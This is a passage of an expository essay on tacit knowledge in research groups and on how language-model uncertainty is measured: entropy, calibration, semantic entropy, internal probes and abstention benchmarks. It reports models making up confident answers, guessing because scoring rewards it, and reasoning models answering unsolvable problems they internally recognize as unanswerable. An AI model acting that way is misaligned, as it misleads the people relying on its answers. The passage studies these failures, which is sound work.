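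For someone who has only a group's documents, it also matters what trace the missing knowledge leaves in them and who could point out that it is missing. The table's answers to these questions and its matching of the two lists are inferences from Collins's definitions. He did not draw up either list with documents or agents in mind.

| Kind in the 2001 list | Nearest kind in the 2010 list | Likely trace in documents | Who could point out the gap |
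|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Relational | A missing value or step that the procedure needs, or no trace at all | The owner, if willing |
| Mismatched salience | Relational | Sometimes the detail itself, with nothing to show that it matters | Either party, once one of them mentions the variable |
| Ostensive | Relational, partly somatic | Words of degree without a measure, such as "carefully" or "a thin film" | A practitioner, by demonstrating |
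| Unrecognized | Relational | At most an incidental sign, such as a photograph of the apparatus | Nobody, until someone compares groups that work differently |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | Somatic or collective | The results of the ability, such as well-formed sentences or sound verdicts | A member who sees a newcomer get it wrong |

Gaps in ostensive knowledge are probably the easiest for a careful reader to notice. An agent can search a protocol for instructions such as "wipe off most of the grease" and ask how much "most" is. It may not be able to use the answer, but it can tell which step needs a demonstration. It may also notice that a concealed value is missing if the next step depends on it.

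Mismatched salience comes with no such warning, so an agent would have to ask the Moscow physicists about the thread, not just whether their book left anything out. With unrecognized knowledge, practitioners give a wrong answer even when asked directly what matters. But a practitioner who does not know that a lead must be short can still describe or photograph how he mounted the capacitor.

Collins compares visiting scientists with anthropologists, who can notice another society's assumptions because those assumptions are unfamiliar to them. An agent is also a stranger to the group it works for, which could help it notice the group's assumptions. But an anthropologist watches people do things differently, while an agent that has only the written protocol sees just the steps the group thought worth writing down, and these may look like everyone else's.

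### Is any knowledge tacit in principle?

Critics have challenged both the weak and the strong ends of Collins's 2010 scheme. Taber calls relational knowledge an "interloper" because if one person knows a fact and hasn't told another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second doesn't know the fact, so neither has tacit knowledge. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, thinks relational knowledge deserves more attention than Collins gave it, because it exposes ambiguities in how tacit and explicit knowledge are related. A secret is tacit only relative to particular circumstances and relationships.

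Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, conclude that anyone who calls knowledge tacit should say for whom and when. This advice is useful when an agent is new to a team. Every member of the team might be able to explain its rule for naming files, but the rule stays tacit for an agent that has only the files until somebody explains it.

Thornton doubts that unrecognized knowledge is knowledge. Builders who copied a short lead were not responding to its length, so it seems nobody knew anything about it. He may well be right that "knowledge" is the wrong word. But someone working from the circuit diagram still lacks a detail that determines whether the laser works, and if Thornton is right, nobody could have told them why the lead had to be short.

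Critics dispute whether collective knowledge, the strong kind, must stay tacit. Drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, Collins argues that rules can never contain all the rules for their own application. In one of his examples, described by Thornton, someone who hears "2, 4, 6, 8" may have to continue with "10, 12, 14, 16" or with "who do we appreciate?" People know which one the occasion calls for, but a rule for choosing would need another rule for how to apply it. Taber is not convinced that this puts the ability beyond explanation. He argues that if people can detect the cues that make one response appropriate, someone could in principle identify the cues, write them down and program a machine with them.

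Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, objects to the idea that a group has knowledge as a group. He argues that Collins's evidence involves only social facts, which are about people interacting with one another, and does not establish a further, collective fact. If he is right, a newcomer who has learned enough from individual members lacks nothing that only the group could supply.

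This dispute matters much less for language models than one might expect, because they learn customs from examples and do not need stated rules. A model's training text is likely to contain both ways of continuing "2, 4, 6, 8", along with enough context to tell an arithmetic exercise from a cheer. Even if Collins is right that nobody could write down a complete rule for choosing, a model may choose correctly. Collins and Thorne say that neural networks have come much closer than earlier kinds of AI to becoming embedded in human societies. A model may therefore acquire knowledge that is tacit in principle, if enough people have written in ways that reflect it, and may still lack a habit that anyone in a small group could explain in a sentence, because nobody there has written anything that shows it.

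In *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* (2013), the sociologist Trevor Pinch, a past collaborator of Collins, raises a different problem, a tension between two of Collins's best-known ideas. When Collins attributes a failed experiment to missing tacit knowledge, he treats the skill as something real that one experimenter has and another lacks. But the experimenter's regress suggests that in a disputed field, scientists can decide who has the skill only by deciding which result is right. Pinch also questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them.

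The tension is most serious in a group with no independent test of its results. If members reject an agent's work, saying the agent doesn't know how they do things, they may have found a real gap in its knowledge or may just disagree with its answer.

### The argument from spoken discourse

Collins and Thorne's case against language models depends mainly on collective knowledge. It starts with a small survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper attacked the standard design of detectors, in which laser light travels through a vacuum. One physicist called the paper professionally done, but the physicists recognized it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it.

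Many of their reasons had little to do with the paper's equations. They had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of achievement, and the journal's authors cited one another too much. They also recognized a typical attack on relativity, the kind physicists had stopped taking seriously long before. Collins also pointed to their training, which had taught them where to direct their attention.

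From this case, Collins and Thorne argue as follows:

1. Experts decide what to take seriously almost entirely by tacit knowledge.
2. They acquire this knowledge through social interaction in small, closed groups.
3. Most of that interaction is talk.
4. Language models learn from written text, and nobody invites them into the groups where the talk takes place.
5. Models therefore cannot separate a fringe idea from a promising new one, except by copying experts' judgements after these have reached print.

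The claim that the judgements are almost entirely tacit seems too strong. An outsider could look up the author's record or count how often the journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody could say how many such citations are too many, and they wonder whether their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, would pass. The reply is fair, but because the facts are on record, it shows only that weighing them takes tacit knowledge.

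A bigger difficulty is that people can learn something by talking and still leave signs of it in what they write. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach a similar verdict from the written record alone, because physicists seldom write about detectors without a vacuum. But Collins and Thorne object that physicists would not accept a measure of how common an idea is as a substitute for judging its relevance, because every radical idea is rare at first. Physicists sometimes briefly consider a wild idea, especially from someone they respect, as they did when Weber claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed.

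Only experiments can show whether writing preserves enough of these judgements, and Collins and Thorne do not report giving the fringe paper to a model. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Physicists asked ChatGPT 5.1 five questions about the fine structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but not derive from theory. Two of the questions were whether the golden ratio or the best way of packing objects together could explain the constant, as some fringe papers maintain. The model found no sound basis for either idea, and two experts gave its five answers between 6 and 10 marks out of 10. When the researchers supplied ten fringe papers and told the model to treat them as authoritative, it answered that packing could explain the constant.

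The unmodified model's answers are evidence that experts' verdicts get written down and that a model can learn them from text. But physicists had already rejected these ideas in print, so the answers don't show how well a model would judge a new idea, which is the subject of Collins and Thorne's argument.

#### The goat test

Collins and Thorne tested models on a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes. One box hides a car and each of the others hides a goat. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. In late April 2025, all 20 models tested recommended switching. The ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne kept all considered that a survivor might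 prefer the goat, which gives milk and does not need petrol.

The contrast is striking, but the human sample was small. Collins and Thorne had discarded four other replies, including a bare "yes" that may have come from someone who reasoned as the models did. More importantly, solving the puzzle doesn't require knowledge found only in the conversation of closed groups. Writers have often mentioned how useful goats are, and the models had almost certainly learned this in training. They failed to apply it to a puzzle whose usual answer came readily.

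Collins and Thorne attribute the result to the lack of any written discussion of the new version. They cite Colin Fraser's earlier version, in which the boxes have glass doors. ChatGPT still recommended switching in 2023 but later gave the right answer, and they suppose that it had picked up discussions of Fraser's puzzle or that developers had corrected it by hand. They expected models to master the apocalypse version within a year or two for the same reasons. Their explanation is hard to test with any published puzzle, because they can attribute each later success to the publication.

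Collins and Thorne's broad conclusion that models fail as soon as someone asks a new kind of question is too strong, even for the models of early 2025, and one of their own examples counts against it. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how. Their narrower idea of overshadowing, which concerns only problems with a dominant standard answer, fits the apocalypse result better.

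### How much of the talk an agent can reach

Some of what experts say to one another is eventually written down. Collins and Thorne describe science as a movement from talk towards text. For example, knowledge about the laser's lead began as a habit of mounting the capacitor in a certain way and later became a published fact about inductance. Collins and Thorne add that new unwritten habits keep arising at the frontier of research, so the written record is always behind current practice.

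After this lag, a discovery reaches print if it matters to enough people, but a group may never publish how it labels its samples. Its internal records may still contain signs of the practice. One entry in the Glasgow notebooks records that the experimenters "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease". An agent with access to the notebooks could infer that the source of the grease mattered, which nothing in the published method would have suggested, and could then ask Fred about it. Researchers have also used language models to put experts' unspoken rules into words.

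Agents can also work inside a group's chat channels, where members settle many things they would once have settled aloud. This weakens the premise that models have no access to expert conversation. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as a continuation of conversation, provided that the people involved already know each other face to face. By that definition, some of the talk that shapes a group's judgements is already text. But people who know each other well leave a great deal out of their messages.

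Collins and Thorne think that models could learn more tacit knowledge from speech, but that this would be dangerous. Scientists protect their discussions by controlling who takes part, and a model that took in speech from everywhere would have no such protection. The danger seems smaller for an agent that works for one laboratory and hears only its discussions, because the laboratory has already decided who takes part in them.

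Some things may be too obvious to insiders to appear even in their messages. Collins and colleagues asked several models whether existing detectors could register an unusual "breathing" gravitational wave. The researchers found some of the suggestions in the answers bizarre because they ignored the practical conditions of the work. For example, nobody can re-aim a large detector, and people who work with one rarely need to remind each other of this.

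#### Interactional expertise

Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do what practitioners do, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about it as they do. A sociologist who has spent years among plumbers may be able to discuss a heating system as a plumber would without being able to install one. After decades among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins himself twice passed an Imitation Game, in which judges question a real member of a group and a pretender and try to tell them apart.

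His success is good evidence that having no hands doesn't by itself prevent a model from understanding a laboratory's practice. Somatic knowledge still matters for hanging the crystal, but much of what a group needs from an assistant, such as spotting an implausible plan, may require only the ability to follow and join the discussion.

Interactional expertise is weaker support for learning from text alone. In Collins and Evans's account, people acquire it by talking with experts and cannot get it from books. Physicists could also correct Collins when he got things wrong, whereas an agent reading a chat archive gets no such correction. He would have learned from any correction that his understanding was incomplete, even if he had not suspected it.

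Collins and Thorne imagine a model that joins the physicists and learns from their conversation, as Collins did. They think it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before specializing, which Collins also lacks. They believe this makes him worse than a physicist at judging fringe papers, despite his success in the Imitation Games. Someone who talks convincingly like an expert may therefore not be able to make all of an expert's decisions, and the same is true of an agent that uses a group's vocabulary fluently.

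### Lacking knowledge and failing to notice the lack

If every premise about spoken discourse were true, models would lack some of what experts know, but they might still be able to notice that they lack it. An agent with no access to a laboratory's conversations could in principle infer from the laboratory's records that its members share an understanding they have not written down.

Collins and Thorne also claim that people assess their own expertise before they say they know something, and that language models do not. They take this claim from earlier work, and it does not follow from their argument about access to talk, so it needs its own evidence from tests of how models respond when they lack information.

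A model can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to notice that it applies. Collins and colleagues told several models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses paired with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that the signal from such a heavy black hole would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect.

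The limit on the mass of neutron stars is standard published physics, so lack of access to experts' conversations cannot explain why most of the models missed it. The request may have contributed by presenting the detection as a fact and asking for an article, so that a model had to depart from the task to object. Agents often receive such instructions from people who take the background for granted.

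The physicists in Collins's survey noticed what they didn't know and used it as evidence. If they had never heard of a journal, they counted that against it, because they expected to have heard of any journal that mattered in their field. An agent new to a laboratory can't reason this way. It has no reason to expect to know the laboratory's labels, so it can't infer from not recognizing a label whether that label is important.

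A written record can give a newcomer some of the warning that an insider would get from experience. Collins proposes, for example, that scientists publish how hard a procedure is. In his made-up example, a group reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that measuring a new sample still takes around seven runs. An agent with this report would learn nothing about grease or thread, but it would have a reason to doubt a steady, plausible number from its own first run.

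## What a language model's uncertainty measures and what it misses

A language model's wrong answers can sound as confident as its right ones, but the computation behind them may contain signs of uncertainty. Researchers look for these signs in the probabilities the model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, its internal activity, and how much its answers vary when the same question is repeated. These methods catch many errors about public facts. They are much less suited to local conventions that look like ordinary usage, because a model can assign high confidence to the ordinary meaning even where the local meaning differs.

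### Token probabilities

A language model selects tokens one at a time according to their probabilities. Each token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Longer answers get lower probabilities just because they contain more tokens. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities.

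Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all the options are equally likely. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), token entropy is close to zero at most steps of an answer and rises sharply at the few steps where the model selects the answer's content. In "hang the crystal from a silk thread", for example, entropy might be low for every word except "silk".

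Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so it appears unsure even though all three answers mean the same thing.

### Stated confidence and calibration

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. The usual standard for judging its reply is calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) measures calibration as the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has a gap of 20 percentage points.

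The first stage of training tends to produce good calibration, because a model that gives systematically wrong probabilities could predict its training text better by adjusting them. Later stages can undo this. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. When models state their confidence in words, they tend to overstate it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a study in which stated confidence exceeded accuracy in every model tested.

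Even perfect calibration may not help anyone find the wrong answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right and always states 60% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is also measured over a whole set of questions, so it can hide errors concentrated in one part of the set. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 95% confidence and gets 950 right. The 50 it gets wrong could be all the questions about one laboratory's conventions. Someone who asked only about those conventions would then get a wrong answer every time, stated with 95% confidence.

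### A trained estimate of whether the model knows

Developers can also train a model to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* calls this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know", and usually computes it with a small classifier added to the model. The correct value for a question is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right, so if a model answers correctly seven times in ten, P(IK) should be 0.7.

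This method can in principle catch an error that a model makes every time, because the training examples show which answers were wrong. But it depends on those examples resembling the questions people later ask. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a simpler version that predicts correctness from the model's final internal state, and it performed worse when tested on a different set of questions from the one it was trained on. A predictor trained on public biology questions would have learned that the standard reading of an abbreviation is usually correct, so it would probably rate that reading as correct even in a laboratory that uses the abbreviation differently.

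### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' own method, semantic entropy, measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random numbers that select each token. The main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model can judge.
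3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. This gives a probability *p*(*c*) for each meaning *c*.
4. Compute the entropy of these probabilities:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

The sum runs over all the meanings, and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. If a model's token probabilities aren't available, a simpler version uses the share of samples in each group as *p*(*c*). Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well.

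Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave dates in January, June and July, but his birthday is in autumn. Semantic entropy detects this kind of answer because three samples with three different meanings have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, the highest possible value for three samples.

Researchers often compare detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.790, entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691, and the predictor based on the model's internal state scored 0.687. The models were small or medium-sized by present standards, but semantic entropy performed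 about equally well on all of them.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method counted the answers as different meanings and reported uncertainty. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every question needs several answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the computation by estimating semantic entropy directly from a model's internal state.

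How much the samples vary also depends on the sampling settings. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits (about 1.33 nats). The paper interprets this variation as uncertainty that token entropy missed. But at zero token entropy, sampling from the same probabilities would give "D" every time, so the two measurements probably used different settings. One such setting, temperature, controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. With a lower temperature, *HACK* (2025) found even more wrong answers that counted as certain by semantic entropy.

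### When the samples agree on the wrong meaning

Consider an invented example. A laboratory notebook contains the instruction "incubate 1 h RT", and an agent has to work out what "RT" means. It samples ten interpretations. Nine are "room temperature", the textbook meaning, and one is "reverse transcription", a way of copying RNA into DNA. The semantic entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats.

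If the ten samples had been divided equally among five meanings, the entropy would have been ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The low value suggests the agent can safely go ahead at room temperature. But in this laboratory "RT" means the rocking table, which stands in a cold room at 4 °C. Everyone there knows this, but nobody has written it down. None of the ten samples contained the right meaning, so the entropy measured only a slight disagreement between two wrong ones.

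The other measures would probably do no better. The tokens of "room temperature" would have high probabilities, and if the agent stated its confidence, it would likely give a high number. All these measures depend on the interpretations the model considers, so an interpretation it gives almost no probability has almost no effect on them, however common it is in the laboratory.

More samples would help only if the model sometimes produces the right meaning. If it gives the rocking table a probability of 5%, ten samples have a 60% chance of missing it, but a hundred will almost certainly include it. If the probability is one in 10,000, even a thousand samples will probably miss it. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* reports that in nine models, the correct concept still had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, depending on the model. Repeated sampling would often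 reveal the correct concept in those cases. In the remaining cases, which were the majority for every model, its probability was lower, and sometimes perhaps almost zero.

Farquhar and colleagues define confabulation narrowly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They say that semantic entropy does not help with errors that a model repeats every time, which fall outside this definition. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers on which all the samples agreed were wrong. It also explains that entropy assumes the model has seen all the possible responses in training and learned their frequencies correctly. The first assumption fails for a laboratory's private abbreviation.

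Semantic entropy is useful for detecting a missing fact when the model has no default answer. Nothing in a question about an unknown person's birthday favours one date, so the model's repeated guesses vary and the entropy is high. But the letters "RT" strongly favour one reading, so repeated guesses agree and the entropy is low, even when the model doesn't know the intended meaning.

Even "I don't know" can be a low-entropy response. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions gives that response with the same low entropy as a confident factual answer, so entropy alone can't distinguish the two.

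#### After the first mistake

In longer work, a wrong guess can also lower the model's uncertainty about what follows. For *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had models write long factual answers and checked their claims against the web. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28–34% lower for false or unsupported claims that directly followed another such claim than for the first one in a run, yet these later claims were nearly four times as common. Chakrabarti's explanation is that once a model has written a claim, that claim becomes part of the text it has to continue. The next words may then be easy to predict even though they rest on a mistake.

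These were written answers, so the result may not fully apply to agents. But if an agent has written "incubate at room temperature" in its plan, it will probably calculate reagent volumes and timings that fit the plan, with little sign of doubt. A check when the agent first interprets "RT" would be more likely to catch an error than a check of the finished protocol, though in the invented example even the first check would miss it.

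### Internal signals for familiar names

A model's internal activity can also indicate whether it recognizes what a question is about. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

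Some patterns were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same patterns distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name. The unknown-name pattern was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", while the known-name pattern was active for the correct versions.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the patterns to see whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the unknown-name pattern in the smaller model, it refused almost all of a sample of questions about unknown names, and also refused to answer about a famous player. When they removed the pattern, the model refused much less often. Strengthening the known-name pattern led it to make up facts about a player who did not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger model. These experiments are good evidence that the patterns influence whether a model declines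 to answer, although Ferrando and colleagues caution that the patterns may be specific to recalling facts.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal activity that leads the model to reply that it has too little information is on by default. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, activity associated with known names suppresses this default and the model answers. The default stays on for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, so the model declines to answer. When researchers artificially activated the "known answer" patterns, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin played chess.

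The mechanism can also fail without interference. According to Anthropic, this can happen when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. Recognition then suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer.

Later work has found that the signal comes in degrees. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a model's internal activity separated obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on the same scale as AUROC. But the paper found that the direction of activity that reveals a hallucination differs from the one that controls it, so a developer who can read the signal cannot assume that strengthening it will stop the model from making things up.

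Such a signal would be useful for a label that a laboratory invented, because the label should register as unfamiliar. It would probably mislead with "RT", which appeared often in the model's training. This is much like recognizing a person's name without knowing the fact being asked about. Misleading familiarity may also help explain why Wu and Xiao's models made more errors on common words with new meanings than on invented words, but Wu and Xiao did not measure internal activity, so this is a guess.

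### Why guessing pays

A model may answer even when it has a usable signal that it doesn't know the answer. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the abbreviation came from. Any laboratory's files probably contain abbreviations this obscure.

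Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to imitate text, which teaches it regular patterns such as spelling much better than isolated facts. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-calibrated model will make up answers at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This applies even if the training text contains no errors. Many local conventions never appear in public text.

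Later training could teach the model to decline instead, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* points, while declining always scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, and only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

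They propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model how many. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. The table shows the expected score for answering, compared with zero for declining.

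| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer when an error costs one point and decline when it costs three.

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on 4,326 factual questions with models that were then among the strongest: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard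 improved every model's score at every penalty.

Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. They declined more often as the penalty for an error rose. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The argument explains well why a developer might prefer a model that guesses. Nobody retrained the models, so the experiment does not show that a model trained under the new rules would make up fewer answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests.

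The more serious problem with an unnoticed convention is that the rule relies on the model's own estimate of *p*. Suppose the agent in the invented example assigns a 90% probability to "RT" meaning room temperature, and a correct answer earns one point while a wrong one loses three. Answering has an expected gain of 0.6 points, so the agent answers, and it loses three points because "RT" means something else. Penalties can make a model act on uncertainty it already has, but they don't make it uncertain about a word it treats as ordinary unless its training also included cases where the ordinary reading was wrong.

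### Learning to expect local meanings

A model can suspect that "RT" in a laboratory notebook might not mean room temperature, even if "rocking table" doesn't occur to it. Its training text contains contracts that redefine everyday words, laboratory manuals with lists of abbreviations, and questions from new employees who misunderstood a term. It may have learned from these which kinds of terms groups tend to use in nonstandard ways. For example, it might expect two-letter abbreviations in notebooks to vary more between laboratories than chemical symbols do.

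Such a model could answer "probably room temperature, but check with the laboratory". If three of the ten sampled answers had been that the meaning depended on local usage and the other seven had been "room temperature", the semantic entropy would have been about 0.61 nats instead of 0.33. A model could be well calibrated about conventions it has never seen. If laboratories use an abbreviation in the standard way 70% of the time, a model that gives the standard meaning 70% confidence is calibrated across laboratories, though it can't identify which ones differ. With a three-point penalty for errors, the model should ask instead of giving a definite answer.

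This is a strong reply to the claim that a model can't be uncertain about a reading it has never considered, since the model can count "something else" as a possible reading. Experiments can test whether models have learned to do this. Wu and Xiao's results give little sign that they have, because DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence was a poor indicator of when it had misread a local term.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a question leaves out something more obvious. They asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without the person or thing the question was about. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models declined to answer or asked for clarification less than 2% of the time with the full questions and 33.7% of the time with the shortened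 ones, and the latter rate was similar for all five models. The models had therefore learned to respond to at least some missing information.

In the other two-thirds of cases they answered, and only 27 of the 471 answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The share of answers that were wrong rose from 39.1% with the full questions to 52.0% with the shortened ones. Words such as "might" or "I think" appeared in 27.3% of wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such hedging was only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56).

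The test may underestimate what the models could do. Sadi and colleagues instructed them to answer "accurately and concisely" and turned their reasoning off or down to the lowest available setting. Some of the shortened questions still strongly suggested one answer, so a guess was sometimes reasonable.

The results are also weak evidence about local conventions. A question about "this chief" is visibly incomplete, but the instruction "incubate 1 h RT" looks complete, so a model would have to draw on what it had learned about other laboratories to doubt it.

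## Whether models decline or ask when information is missing

Researchers have tested many models on questions that cannot be answered as written, usually because information is missing. Recent models often notice a missing attachment, and some notice a missing number. But in most of these tests a careful reader can see that something is missing, while a sentence that relies on a local convention can look complete.

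### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with others that it should. It covers five reasons to abstain: nobody knows the answer, the question leaves out necessary information, it rests on a false premise, it calls for a subjective judgement, or the answer may have changed since the model's training. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kg but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Asking for the weight and saying "I don't know" both count as abstaining.

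The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. Across 20 models from mid-2025 or earlier, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers. In the two reasoning models tested, abstention was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were built from, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning models usually do best.

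Two pairs of models are a small sample, but other results in the paper fit the same pattern. When one of the reasoning models had more room to reason, it solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on some datasets less often. In another family of models, abstention fell during the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. If every training problem has a solution, abstaining earns no reward, much as it earns no credit under the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticized.

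Later models handle the most obvious gaps much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided making things up on 93.8% of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. The model also did so on 84.8% of prompts that called for a tool it did not have, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

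Models of late 2025 had more trouble when numbers were missing. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 as abstaining on 62% to 68% of the unanswerable problems in one of AbstentionBench's mathematics sets. None of them abstained on a problem it could have answered. These figures are only a rough guide to current performance because they are second-hand and newer models have replaced all three.

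### Recognizing the problem and answering anyway

A model that answers an impossible question may not have noticed that it was impossible, or may have noticed and answered anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated which happens in reasoning models. They used mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting key information. In one, the task is to find the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗, which is never defined.

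The five models were instructed to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem didn't give enough information, but they abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. On the rest, they made up the missing detail or kept trying the same approaches until they reached the length limit.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts where the model had kept repeating the same reasoning, it correctly abstained at one or more of these points. The models could also usually explain what was wrong with the problem, but the request for an explanation revealed that the problem was unanswerable, so this is weaker evidence that they had recognized it on their own.

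The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, using 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most of them classified over 80% of new problems correctly. A model's internal activity therefore contains information about whether a problem is solvable, but a probe can't show that the model uses it when deciding what to answer.

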